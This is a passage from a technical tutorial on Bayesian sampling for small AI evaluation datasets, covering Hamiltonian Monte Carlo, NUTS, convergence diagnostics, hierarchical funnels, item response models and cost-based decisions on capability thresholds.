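Nearly all of those points would also fall where the posterior has almost no probability. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) explains this by dividing each axis into three equal parts. The central box then takes up a third of the space in one dimension, a ninth in two and a twenty-seventh in three. In many dimensions, the region near the posterior's peak has so little volume that it holds almost none of the probability, despite its high density. Far from the peak, there is plenty of volume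 but the density is negligible. Most of the probability lies in a thin shell between the two, called the typical set. For 100 independent standard normal unknowns, the shell is about 10 units from the peak.

Random-walk Metropolis, a simple form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm that PyMC once relied on, moves slowly through this shell. It accepts each random jump with probability min(1, new density / old density). In the 100-dimensional example, a jump with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction typically lowers the log density by about 50, so the sampler almost never accepts it. It accepts jumps a quarter of that size fairly often, but they go in random directions and largely cancel out. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) gives the computation needed for one independent draw as roughly proportional to D² for random-walk Metropolis and D^(5/4) for Hamiltonian Monte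 Carlo, where D is the number of unknowns. Going from 10 unknowns to 100 therefore multiplies the computation by 100 for the first and by about 18 for the second.

### From the program to a gradient

Take 7 passes in 10 again, this time with a Normal(0, 1.5) prior on the logit, a. Each line of the program that contains a distribution adds one term to the log density. Leaving out constants, the total is

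7a − 10 log(1 + eᵃ) − a²/4.5

The first two terms come from the binomial likelihood and the last from the prior.

The sampler also needs the gradient, which is the slope of the log density with respect to each unknown. Automatic differentiation computes it by splitting the function into elementary operations and applying the chain rule to them in reverse order. At a = 0, the software calculates eᵃ = 1, then 1 + eᵃ = 2, then the logarithm. Working backwards, −10 log(u) has slope −10/u = −5 at u = 2, and u changes at the same rate as a, so this term contributes −5. The first term contributes 7 and the prior 0, which makes the gradient 2. For any a, with p as the corresponding success probability, it is

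7 − 10p − a/2.25

This is the observed number of passes minus the expected number, minus a pull towards zero from the prior. The result is exact up to rounding, and getting all the slopes takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one density evaluation, however many unknowns there are. Estimating the slopes by nudging each of 56 unknowns in turn would take 57 evaluations.

PyMC's backend derives the gradient as a second graph of operations and compiles that graph. PyMC 6.0 made Numba, which compiles numerical Python code, the default compiler.

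The sampler needs to move freely in every direction, but probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and standard deviations above 0. Stan and PyMC therefore sample the logit of a probability and the logarithm of a standard deviation, then convert the draws back. Changing the scale stretches some regions more than others, so the software multiplies the density by a correction factor, which is θ(1−θ) for the logit. In the first Stan program, which has a uniform prior, the density on the logit scale is therefore proportional to θ⁸(1−θ)⁴. It peaks at θ = 8/12, while the density for θ itself peaks at 7/10, although both describe the same Beta(8, 4) posterior.

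### One leapfrog step by hand

Physicists developed Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in the late 1980s to study the structure of protons and neutrons. The method treats the current values of the unknowns as the position of a moving particle. Following the gradient alone would take the particle to the peak, away from most of the probability, so the method also gives it momentum. Betancourt compares the particle to a satellite, which falls to the ground if it starts at rest but stays in orbit with enough sideways momentum.

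At the start of each iteration, the sampler draws a fresh random momentum r for each unknown, from a standard normal distribution in the simplest version. The particle's total energy is

H = −(log density) + r²/2

Along an exact path, H stays constant. The particle speeds up as it moves towards higher density and slows down as it moves away. A computer can only approximate the path, and Stan and PyMC use the leapfrog method, which alternates between updating momentum and position. With step size ε, it updates the momentum for half a step, the position for a full step and the momentum for another half step. Here is one step from a = 0 with r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1:

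| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at a = 0 | 7 − 10 × 0.5 − 0 | 2 |
| Half step for momentum | 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 | 0.6 |
| Full step for position | 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Gradient at a = 0.06 | 7 − 5.150 − 0.027 | 1.823 |
| Half step for momentum | 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.823 | 0.691 |

The step changes the energy from 7.0565 to 7.0556, a small error caused by moving in discrete steps. Basic Hamiltonian Monte Carlo corrects for this error by accepting the end of the path with probability min(1, exp(starting energy − final energy)), which is 1 here.

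One step raises the success rate only from 50% to 51.5%. If the sampler keeps going, the particle passes the peak at a = 0.70, slows down, and after 17 steps reaches a = 1.52, where the success rate is 82%, before turning back. A single iteration can therefore cross most of the posterior, and the sampler would very likely accept the move because the energy has hardly changed.

### When to stop

If the path is too short, the sampler reverts to a slow random walk, while a path that is too long wastes computation by taking the particle back towards its starting point. Before NUTS, users had to set the number of steps by hand, often after trial runs.

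NUTS stops when the path makes a U-turn. Hoffman and Gelman's test multiplies the displacement between the two ends of the path by the momentum at each end. A negative product means that going further would bring the ends closer together. NUTS builds the path by repeatedly doubling it, adding 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, and chooses at random each time whether to extend it forwards or backwards in simulated time. If the sampler only ran forwards until the U-turn, the stopping point would depend on where the path began, and the draws would no longer follow the posterior.

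Suppose every doubling in the example goes forwards. After four doublings, the path has 15 steps and is still moving away from the start. The fifth doubling would add 16 more, but the particle turns round at step 17, and the sampler detects the U-turn four steps into the new section. It discards that section and chooses the next draw from the 16 points it already has, including the starting point. Current versions of Stan favour points from the later doublings, which tend to be further from the start.

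By default, Stan allows at most ten doublings, or 1,023 steps. If many iterations reach this limit, the run will be slow and its draws may be strongly correlated. Stan's *MCMC Sampling* says that this usually happens when the step size has to be small for one part of the posterior, so the sampler moves slowly through the rest.

### Warm-up

NUTS still needs a step size and a scale for each unknown. It sets both during warm-up, the first iterations, which the software leaves out of the results. For a normal posterior, leapfrog becomes unstable if the step is longer than twice the smallest standard deviation. In the 7-in-10 example the limit is about 1.2, so the step of 0.1 was much smaller than necessary.

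A Stan warm-up of 1,000 iterations has three stages. In the first 75 iterations, the sampler searches for the region with most of the probability and adjusts only the step size. It then uses windows of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 500 iterations to estimate the variance of each unknown and rescale the unknowns to a similar spread. Each window starts its estimates afresh so that poor early ones don't carry over. The last 50 iterations fine-tune the step size, aiming for an average acceptance probability of 0.8. Raising this target to 0.95 or 0.99 makes the steps smaller and is usually the first thing to try when the sampler reports divergences.

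This tuning works well if one set of scales suits the whole posterior. The Stan manual warns that it is much less effective when the curvature varies across the posterior, and gives the example of a hierarchical model with little data per level. Analysing a small AI evaluation often involves this kind of model.

Nutpie, the package that PyMC now uses by default when it is installed, learns the scales faster because it also uses the gradients, which helps to explain its shorter default warm-up. For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, the gradient at x is −(x−m)/s². Two draws and their gradients are enough to calculate s exactly, whereas an estimate from the spread of the draws alone would still be off by several percent after a hundred draws. Real posteriors are not exactly normal, so the advantage is smaller in practice. Seyboldt, Carlson and Carpenter (2026) compared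 the methods on 114 models in *Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence*. Nutpie's version with a separate scale for each unknown beat the standard Stan and PyMC approach by a median factor of 1.3, and a version that also adjusts for the main correlations beat it by a factor of 4.

### R-hat

Samplers usually run several chains, which are separate runs from different starting points. Stan picks each starting value at random between −2 and 2 on the unconstrained scale, which corresponds to 0.12 to 0.88 for a probability. If the chains have all explored the posterior, they should give similar results.

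R-hat measures whether they do. The software splits each chain in half, so that it can also detect a chain that is still drifting, and computes the mean and variance of each half. For long chains,

R-hat ≈ √(1 + V/W)

where V is the variance of the half-chain means and W is the average variance within the halves. If the halves agree, V is close to 0 and R-hat is close to 1. If one of four chains is centred a full posterior standard deviation away from the others, V/W is 0.21 and R-hat is 1.10. An older rule of thumb accepted values up to 1.1, so it would barely have caught this chain. A shift of only 0.3 standard deviations is enough to reach 1.01.

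Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, found further problems with this formula. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one of which had only a third of the others' variance. R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions, because the formula compares means and all four chains had the same mean. A chain like this gets the tails of the posterior wrong, and therefore the ends of the credible interval too. Their improved version replaces the draws with their ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. It also compares how far each chain's draws lie from the median, which reveals differences in spread. The main analysis packages for Stan and PyMC now use this version.

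R-hat only compares the chains with one another. In the two-parameter item response model, changing the sign of every discrimination, ability and difficulty leaves every prediction the same, so if the priors allow both signs, the posterior can have two mirror-image peaks. When some chains find one peak and some the other, R-hat is far above 1. But if each of four chains is equally likely to end up at either peak, all four will choose the same one with probability one in eight, and R-hat will then be close to 1. Missing the other peak does no harm here, because both peaks give the same predictions, but R-hat could be just as close to 1 if all the chains had missed a different explanation of the data.

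### Effective sample size and trace plots

Successive draws in a chain are usually correlated, so 4,000 draws contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size, or ESS, estimates how many independent draws would be equally informative about a given quantity:

ESS = N / (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations at all lags)

If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor at each further lag, the effective sample size (ESS) is the number of draws divided by 19, so the 4,000 draws have an ESS of about 210. NUTS can also produce draws that alternate between the two sides of the posterior, and then the ESS can exceed the number of draws.

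The simulation error of a posterior mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS. An ESS of 400 gives an error of 5% of the posterior standard deviation, which is small enough for most purposes. Tail probabilities need more draws. If the true posterior probability that a system exceeds a threshold is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.1 percentage points with an ESS of 400 and 0.3 points with 4,000. Vehtari and colleagues recommend calculating a separate tail ESS for the ends of credible intervals, because a chain can sample the middle of the posterior well but the tails poorly. ESS is itself estimated from the draws, so it can be high even if the sampler has missed part of the posterior.

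A trace plot shows each unknown's value against the iteration number, with one line per chain. Good chains overlap in a dense, noisy band that Luettgau and colleagues compare to a hairy caterpillar. A stuck or drifting chain stands out, but slight differences between chains are easy to miss, and few people will inspect hundreds of plots. Vehtari and colleagues prefer rank plots, which rank the draws from all the chains together and show a histogram of each chain's ranks. If the chains agree, every histogram is roughly flat. PyMC 6.0's release notes also recommend rank plots over trace plots.

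### Divergences

Leapfrog normally keeps the energy nearly constant. Where the posterior curves too sharply for the step size, the simulated path can move far from the true one, and the energy rises sharply. Stan reports a divergence when the increase exceeds 1,000 and never uses the points beyond it as draws. The draws may therefore miss part of the posterior, which in hierarchical models is often the narrow neck of a funnel, where τ is small.

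More draws don't fix a divergence, because the new chains will probably have trouble in the same place. A smaller step size may help, or rewriting the model in the non-centred form. A few divergences can be harmless, but this is hard to tell from the draws alone. A run without divergences may still have missed part of the posterior, because a chain that never comes near the difficult region produces no warning. In a blog post about sampler improvements expected in 2026, Bob Carpenter, one of Stan's developers, writes that NUTS can "fail silently" on funnels, with over-optimistic values for R-hat and ESS.

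The Bayesian fraction of missing information (BFMI) is another diagnostic, based on energy. The total energy changes between iterations only when the sampler draws a new momentum. A low BFMI indicates that these changes are small compared with the range of energies in the posterior, so the chain takes a long time to get into the tails and back.

### How strict the limits should be

HiBayES has two sets of recommendations, one in Luettgau and colleagues' paper and one in the software's default settings, which *Checkers* lists.

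| | Vehtari and colleagues | Luettgau and colleagues | HiBayES software defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Below 1.01 | Close to 1, ideally 1.00 | Below 1.01 |
| Effective sample size | Above 400 | At least the number of draws per chain, such as 4,000 | Above 1,000, for both centre and tails |
| Chains | At least 4 | 4 | No check |
| Divergences | No limit given | Ideally 0 | 0 |
| BFMI | No limit given | No limit given | At least 0.20 |

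With four chains, the paper's rule requires the effective sample size (ESS) to be at least a quarter of the total number of draws. This tests how efficiently the sampler works but is a poor test of precision. A run with only 100 draws per chain would pass with an ESS of 100, while a run with 4,000 draws per chain would fail with an ESS of 3,000, even though its estimates would be far more precise. A fixed minimum makes more sense, and the software's minimum of 1,000 is reasonable for most evaluations. An analyst who reports a small tail probability should calculate its simulation error directly.

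For BFMI, Stan's diagnostic tool used a stricter minimum of 0.3 in version 2.33.

No set of diagnostic thresholds guarantees that the draws are right. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem" and propose calculating R-hat at different quantiles of the posterior, which catches some failures that other versions miss. Even a perfect diagnostic would show only that the software had computed the posterior correctly. If the prior is bad or the likelihood ignores overdispersion, NUTS will sample the wrong posterior without warning.

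### Faster approximations

Both tools also offer methods that approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a normal one. These are faster than NUTS but can get the width of the posterior wrong, and the width is often the main reason for doing a Bayesian analysis.

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the log density and fits a normal curve with the same curvature there. For 7 passes in 10, the peak is at a = 0.70 and the curvature gives a standard deviation of 0.61. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.64, so the approximation is good. It can be much worse for a hierarchical model. If the program draws the domain effects directly from Normal(μ, τ), and the prior on τ doesn't rule out values near zero, the joint density rises without limit as τ approaches zero and all the effects approach μ, so there is no usable peak. The embedded Laplace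 approximation in Stan 2.39 avoids this by approximating only the normally distributed effects, for given values of parameters such as μ and τ. NUTS can still sample μ and τ.

Automatic differentiation variational inference, or ADVI, adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. The usual version treats all the unknowns as independent. Its measure of closeness also penalises the approximation much more for including regions where the posterior has little probability than for missing regions where it has a lot, so the result tends to be too narrow. For two normally distributed unknowns with correlation ρ, the best independent approximation has the right means, but its standard deviations are the correct ones multiplied by √(1−ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, they are 44% of the correct size.

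Strong correlations are common in evaluation models because raising both average ability and task difficulty can leave the predicted results much the same. Suppose a system's ability is estimated at half a logit above a threshold, with a true posterior standard deviation of 1. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is 69%. If the approximation shrinks the standard deviation to 0.44, that probability rises to 87%.

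Pathfinder, a newer method, climbs towards the posterior's peak from a random starting point, builds a normal approximation at each stage, and keeps the one it estimates to be closest to the posterior. The best approximation may come from partway up, so the method depends less on the peak than Laplace does. Zhang and Carpenter (2021), in *Pathfinder*, found its draws better than ADVI's and about as good as those from short runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with 10 to 100 times fewer evaluations of the density and gradient. That makes it a good way to find starting points for NUTS, but matching short runs doesn't show that its draws are accurate enough for final results.

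Analysts can also check these approximations with the k̂ diagnostic from leave-one-out cross-validation. They weight each approximate draw by the ratio of the true density to the approximate one, and the same k̂ limit of about 0.7 applies. For most small evaluations, though, NUTS should finish within minutes, so an approximation offers little benefit.

### Samplers that change their step size

NUTS adapts the length of its path but uses a fixed step size after warm-up. *The Within-Orbit Adaptive Leapfrog No-U-Turn Sampler* (2025) introduced WALNUTS, which can also shorten its steps along the path. At regular intervals of simulated time, it tries a step and keeps halving the step size until the energy error is below a set limit. This allows small steps in sharply curved regions and large ones elsewhere. In tests on posteriors with widely varying scales, including a funnel, WALNUTS was substantially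 more efficient and robust than NUTS. Carpenter notes that WALNUTS can be slower than NUTS for the same number of gradient evaluations on posteriors that NUTS already handles well.

The developers released a first version of their WALNUTS package, Walnutpie, in August 2026. It runs Stan, PyMC and NumPyro models but isn't an official Stan project. It can stop automatically once R-hat for the overall log density is low enough. In the forum thread *Walnutpie version 0.0.1 release*, the developers posted results from 34 test runs, 11 of which failed the convergence check. The results exclude runs that broke down during warm-up.

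Four of the 11 failures involved "eight schools", a textbook hierarchical model with one noisy estimate for each of eight groups. An evaluation with eight domains would be about the same size. In the non-centred form, the chains stopped after roughly 140 to 200 draws each, when R-hat was acceptable for the log density but still about 1.02 for some unknowns. A stricter stopping rule should fix that. The centred form ran for the full 1,000 draws in each of 16 chains and still had an effective sample size of only about 100 for its worst unknown. One of the developers says the hardest cases have very little data, such as four or eight data points, and that neither form samples well in them.

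## Where automatic sampling fails on small evaluation datasets

The eight schools model is hard to sample because it has so little data, and many AI evaluations are just as small. They also contain tasks that an AI system passes or fails on every attempt, and they often cover hundreds of tasks but only a dozen systems. These features cause different problems, some of which Stan and PyMC report much more clearly than others.

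### The funnel

If the between-group standard deviation τ is 1, the group effects η_j can differ by a logit or two, but if τ is 0.01, they must all be nearly equal to the shared mean μ. With plenty of data in each group, the results usually show which value of τ is closer to the truth. When data are scarce, both remain plausible, so the sampler has to explore both. On a plot of one group's effect against log τ, the posterior is wide where τ is large and very narrow where τ is small, a shape statisticians call a funnel.

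In the neck at τ = 0.01, leapfrog steps must stay below about 0.02, twice the smallest standard deviation, to remain stable. Steps that short take a very long time to cross the wide part, while steps that suit the wide part are too large for the neck and cause divergences. Warm-up can't solve this because it settles on a single step size and one scale per unknown.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) describes a second obstacle. Total energy stays constant along a path, so the log density can change only as much as the kinetic energy does, typically by about half the number of unknowns. A funnel's log density varies much more than this between the neck and the wide part, so the sampler needs many iterations to get from one to the other, however small its steps.

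The usual repair is the non-centred form, which the three-level PyMC model above already uses. Here it is next to the equivalent centred form:

```python
# Centred
domain = pm.Normal("domain", mu=mu, sigma=sd_domain, shape=n_domains)

# Non-centred
z_domain = pm.Normal("z_domain", mu=0, sigma=1, shape=n_domains)
domain = mu + sd_domain * z_domain
```

The sampler samples the effects directly in the centred form and the standardised effects z in the non-centred form. The prior on z has a standard deviation of 1 whatever the value of τ.

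*Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* (Vehtari, 2021) compares the two forms in Stan on summer temperatures from Kilpisjärvi, Finland. The data contain three monthly temperatures for each of 62 years, the same shape as an evaluation with three scored attempts at each of 62 tasks. The table shows the results for τ, the standard deviation between years.

| | Centred, default settings | Centred, much smaller steps | Non-centred, default settings |
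|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Effective sample size | 19 | 28 | 1,382 |
| 5% point of the posterior | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Vehtari raised the target acceptance probability to 0.999 for the middle column. This removed the divergences, but the chains still rarely entered the neck, and he warns that the estimates would be biased. An analyst who checked only for divergences would have accepted this run.

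The log densities in his output fit Betancourt and Girolami's explanation. The model has 65 unknowns, so a path can typically change the log density by about 32. The middle 90% of draws spanned a log-density range of about 131 in the default centred run, compared with 22 in the non-centred run.

### When the non-centred form hurts

The non-centred form works well when a group has little data, but it can create a new funnel when a group has a lot. For example, an AI system might pass half the tasks on each of two benchmarks, one with 10 tasks and the other with 3,000. If μ and τ are known, the partial-pooling formula gives a standard deviation for η_j of 1/√(1/τ² + 1/s_j²), where s_j² is the sampling variance. Dividing by τ gives the standard deviation of z_j.

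| τ | 10 tasks, centred | 10 tasks, non-centred | 3,000 tasks, centred | 3,000 tasks, non-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.034 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Warm-up can correct for a column whose numbers are all small, but not for one whose numbers change with τ. For the small benchmark, the standard deviation changes by a factor of about 50 in the centred form and 2 in the non-centred form. For the large one, the factors are about 4 and 26. The results on 3,000 tasks determine μ + τz very precisely, so whenever the sampler changes τ, it has to change z to compensate.

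Betancourt and Girolami found the same pattern in simulations. As they made the data noisier, the non-centred form became more efficient than the centred form, and its advantage grew with the number of unknowns. They add that when the centred form is better, each group often has enough data to make partial pooling unnecessary.

An evaluation can easily include both kinds of benchmark, and then neither form suits all of it. The analyst can centre the large benchmarks and non-centre the small ones, or use a compromise for each group:

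x_j = w_j × μ + τ^(w_j − 1) × (η_j − μ)

The sampler moves x_j. Setting w_j to 1 gives the centred form, setting it to 0 gives the non-centred form, and values in between give intermediate forms. Choosing the weights takes tuning or a preliminary approximation. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) instead changes the sampler's scales as it moves, in a way the paper shows is equivalent to non-centring. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) review these options in *Sampling the Funnel* and conclude that no method is yet exact, general and light enough on computation for routine use.

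The non-centred form is the better starting point for small evaluations, and brms and Bambi both use it by default. Luettgau and colleagues also used it to compare two AI systems on benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. The centred form would probably have been more efficient with so many questions, but their model had only eight benchmark effects, so the difference in running time was probably small.

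### All passes or all failures

Suppose an AI system passes all ten attempts at a task. If a is the logit of its success probability, the likelihood is

(1 + e^(−a))^(−10)

The likelihood is 0.94 at a = 5 and 0.9995 at a = 10, and it keeps rising towards 1 without reaching a maximum. Under a flat prior on a, the area under this curve is infinite, so the posterior is improper, meaning that no constant can rescale it to a total probability of 1. A uniform prior on the probability itself gives a proper posterior, Beta(11, 1), because that prior isn't flat on a.

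Any proper prior on the logit also makes the posterior proper, but the results then depend heavily on which one the analyst chose. Here are the 95% credible intervals for ten passes in ten:

| Prior | Lower end | Upper end | Failure rate at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 1.5) on the logit | 69% | 98.7% | 1 in 78 |
| Uniform on the probability | 72% | 99.8% | 1 in 435 |
| Normal(0, 5) on the logit | 85% | 99.9995% | 1 in 200,000 |
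| Normal(0, 10) on the logit | 91% | almost 100% | 1 in 14 billion |

Ten straight passes are about as likely with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as with 1 in a billion, so the upper end of the credible interval comes almost entirely from the prior. The prior also affects the lower end, because a wide prior on the logit puts more weight on success rates near 0% and 100%, and the ten passes rule out rates near 0%, leaving the weight near 100%.

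Regression models have the same problem when a variable perfectly splits the passes from the failures, which statisticians call separation. For example, a system might pass every task shorter than an hour and fail every longer one. The likelihood then keeps increasing as the estimated drop in success gets steeper, so no finite slope maximizes it.

Vehtari demonstrates this failure with ten data points. Without priors, all 4,000 of Stan's iterations either diverged or reached the limit on path length. R-hat was 3.3, and the average slope was about 10⁴⁵. A Normal(0, 10) prior removed all the warnings and gave a 90% interval for the slope of 5.8 to 25. A Cauchy prior with the same scale, which allows much larger values, gave 7.5 to 80, also without warnings, although its effective sample size was only about 310. Stan's warnings make a missing prior obvious, but they don't show when the upper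 end of an interval comes from the prior.

Stan also has an optional "pedantic" mode that checks the code and lists parameters without priors. It would have caught the first mistake before sampling began.

Hierarchical models give finite estimates for tasks with all passes or all failures, because the shared distribution acts as their prior. But if every task is like this, the data can't rule out arbitrarily large values of τ, the scale of that distribution. As τ grows, the success probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the likelihood levels off at a positive value, so a flat prior on τ gives an improper posterior. With a proper prior, the choice of prior largely determines how far the tasks' logits are from zero.

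### Item response models with few AI systems

In the two-parameter item response model, the logit of success is a × (θ − b), with ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a. If θ = 1, b = 0.5 and a = 2, the logit is 1. As well as the shift and the sign reversal already described, a change of scale leaves this prediction the same:

| Change | θ | b | a | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
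| Add 3 to ability and difficulty | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Double ability and difficulty, halve discrimination | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse all the signs | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |

The data can't determine the zero point, unit or direction of the ability scale, because changing any of these consistently across all systems and tasks leaves the likelihood of the whole dataset the same. The analyst therefore has to set them.

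Fixing one system's ability at 0 sets the zero point of the ability scale but not its unit. Stan's user guide instead gives the abilities a Normal(0, 1) prior, which sets both, and fixes the direction by requiring discrimination to be positive. With this constraint, the model can't represent tasks on which weaker systems do better. Such tasks exist, for instance when the answer key is wrong, and it's better to look for them before fitting the model.

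The guide's approach was designed for exams with hundreds of students. A Normal(0, 1) prior on 400 abilities fixes the zero point to within about 0.05 (one standard deviation) and the unit to within about 4%. With 12 AI systems, these uncertainties grow to about 0.29 and 20%. All the abilities and difficulties can then shift together, which widens their individual intervals and slows the sampler. The difference between two abilities doesn't depend on the zero point, so it is safer to report.

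In AI evaluations, it is better to fix the zero point using the tasks, since there are more of them. If 250 difficulties have a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, they fix the zero point to within about 0.13. The analyst can also fix it exactly by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero, which both Stan and PyMC support, and can set the unit by fixing the average log discrimination at 0.

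These constraints don't add any information about individual tasks. Suppose the five strongest of 12 systems pass a task and the other seven fail it. Because ability perfectly separates the passes from the failures, the likelihood keeps rising as the task's discrimination grows, and only the prior limits the estimate. With 400 students, at least one weak student will usually guess correctly or one strong student will slip up, which limits how high the discrimination can plausibly be. Even so, Stan's guide reports that the simpler Rasch model was "fairly sensitive to the prior" with 400 students and 100 questions, where a quarter of the answers were missing and about 30,000 remained. Twelve systems that each attempt 250 tasks once produce only 3,000.

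### Redundant averages

A similar problem arises when a model includes several overall averages. Luettgau and colleagues' GAIA model has one for the AI systems, one for the difficulty levels and one for the tasks. Only their sum affects the predictions, and the priors determine how that sum is divided among the three, so the separate averages mean very little.

Stan's *Problematic Posteriors* shows how much extra computation this can require. Its examples used an early version of Stan that allowed longer paths than the current one. With a single average, each draw took about 3 leapfrog steps. Splitting that average into two with Normal(0, 10) priors raised the number of steps to about 150, and removing the priors raised it to about 1,400. Without priors, R-hat for the two averages was 5.2, but their sum was still estimated correctly.

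With proper priors, the sampler may give no warning. Vehtari added a redundant average to a regression with 1,000 data points, and the diagnostics stayed within their limits even though the two averages had a correlation of −0.999. The main clue was that each chain took several seconds instead of less than a tenth of a second. Plotting one average against the other makes the problem easy to spot, and removing the redundant term fixes it.

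### Clean diagnostics from the wrong model

Another of Vehtari's examples fits a model with a single centre to 20 data points that actually come from two clusters. When the clusters were around −5 and 5, different chains settled near different clusters and R-hat was 1.7. When they were around −3 and 3, the chains moved between them easily and R-hat was 1.0. The model was wrong in both cases, but the diagnostics were bad only when the posterior was hard to explore.

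To test the model itself, the analyst can use a posterior predictive check, which compares the real results with results simulated from the fitted model. The procedure is:

1. Take one draw from the posterior, with a value for every unknown.
2. Use those values to simulate a complete table of passes and failures.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated table, such as the number of tasks on which all attempts agree.
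4. Repeat for many draws and see where the summary of the real table falls among the simulated ones.

Suppose an AI system attempts each of 20 tasks ten times. It passes every attempt on nine tasks, fails every attempt on another nine, and passes half the attempts on the remaining two. All ten attempts therefore have the same result on 18 of the 20 tasks. The next table shows the average number of such tasks that different statistical models would produce in a new set of 20. For simplicity, it uses fixed parameter values instead of posterior draws, and an average score of 50%.

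| Model | Tasks where all ten attempts agree |
|---|---|
| One success rate for all tasks | 0.04 |
| Task effects with τ = 1, binomial | 1.2 |
| Task effects with τ = 2, binomial | 4.6 |
| Task effects with τ = 5, binomial | 11.7 |
| Task effects with τ = 10, binomial | 15.6 |
| Beta-binomial with κ = 0.1, no task effects | 17.5 |
| Real table | 18 |

The single-rate model matches the average score exactly but almost never produces a task on which all attempts agree. Adding task effects helps, but even at τ = 5 only about 1 simulated table in 400 has 18 or more such tasks. A prior that favours small values of τ could therefore cause a binomial model to fail this check. The Beta-binomial model passes, but so would a binomial model with a very large τ, so the check can't distinguish between the two explanations.

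The result also depends on whether the simulation uses the same tasks or new ones. At τ = 2, simulating the same 20 tasks with their fitted effects gives about 10 tasks on which all attempts agree, compared with 4.6 for new tasks. Simulating the same tasks makes the check easier to pass because their effects were already fitted to the real results. Simulating new tasks is a better test of the shared distribution, which the model uses to predict performance on tasks outside the benchmark.

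Nearly any model with a free average will reproduce the overall score, so an analyst learns very little by checking it. More useful summaries for an evaluation include the number of tasks with no passes, the spread of scores between domains and the score on the longest tasks.

Luettgau and colleagues list posterior predictive checks as an additional way to assess convergence, but don't cover them in their paper. These checks test whether the model fits the data, and chains can converge perfectly on a model that fails them. In the paper's WAIC comparison, the Beta-binomial model predicted the GAIA results better than two alternatives. A posterior predictive check could have shown whether it also reproduced the all-or-nothing pattern that motivated its use.

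### Cheap runs, harder posteriors

On small evaluations, Stan and PyMC still compute gradients and set path lengths automatically, and a model with a few dozen unknowns usually runs in seconds or minutes. But with less data, the posterior's shape depends more on the prior and on how the analyst wrote the model, and the software can't set either. A run with default settings therefore needs more scrutiny on 20 tasks than on 20,000.

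Short runs leave time for that scrutiny. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida recommend simulation-based calibration for every new combination of model and sampler. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates an evaluation with them, fits the model to the simulated results, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the computation is correct, 50% credible intervals should contain the true values in about half of the repetitions. At ten seconds per fit, 300 repetitions take 50 minutes. The procedure can reveal a funnel that the sampler keeps missing, or a coding mistake in the model. Because the simulated data come from the model being tested, it can't detect a wrong likelihood, and the analyst still needs a posterior predictive check on the real results.

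## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed

After fitting and checking the model, the analyst has a few thousand posterior draws of an AI system's success rate. A developer or regulator usually needs a yes-or-no answer on whether the system has crossed the capability threshold, the level of performance at which someone is meant to act.

### Close calls

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the problem with a threshold of 25% correct answers on a benchmark. Few people would dispute that a system scoring 75% has crossed it, but calling 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky is much harder to defend. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a score without an uncertainty estimate can't settle such cases, and that the decision should rest on probabilities.

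The probability that a system's true success rate exceeds the threshold, called the exceedance probability, is the share of posterior draws above the threshold. It changes only slightly when results differ slightly. With 1,000 tasks and a uniform prior, a system that passes 249 tasks has a 48% probability of a true success rate above 25%, and a system that passes 251 has a 54% probability.

Someone still has to decide how high the probability must be before anyone acts. Let c_f be the cost of a false alarm (acting although the system is below the threshold) and c_m the cost of a miss (not acting although it is above). If P is the exceedance probability, acting has an expected cost of c_f × (1 − P) and not acting has an expected cost of c_m × P. Acting is cheaper when

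P > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.10. Manufacturers face the same choice when they approve a production process after measuring a small sample of parts. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the same rule for that case.

This rule also has a sharp cut-off, since values of 0.099 and 0.101 lead to different decisions. But both decisions have the same expected loss at the cut-off, so choosing the wrong one near it adds little expected loss.

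The rule also creates a safety margin. With a 25% threshold, a cut-off of 0.10 and a uniform prior, the highest score that avoids action depends on the size of the evaluation:

| Tasks | Highest score that avoids action |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2 passes (10%) |
| 100 | 19 passes (19%) |
| 1,000 | 232 passes (23.2%) |

Factories often use a fixed margin instead, called a guard band. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes guard bands as implicit approximations to the cost-based rule. A fixed margin that suits an evaluation with 1,000 tasks would be far too small for one with 20.

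### No passes in 20 tasks

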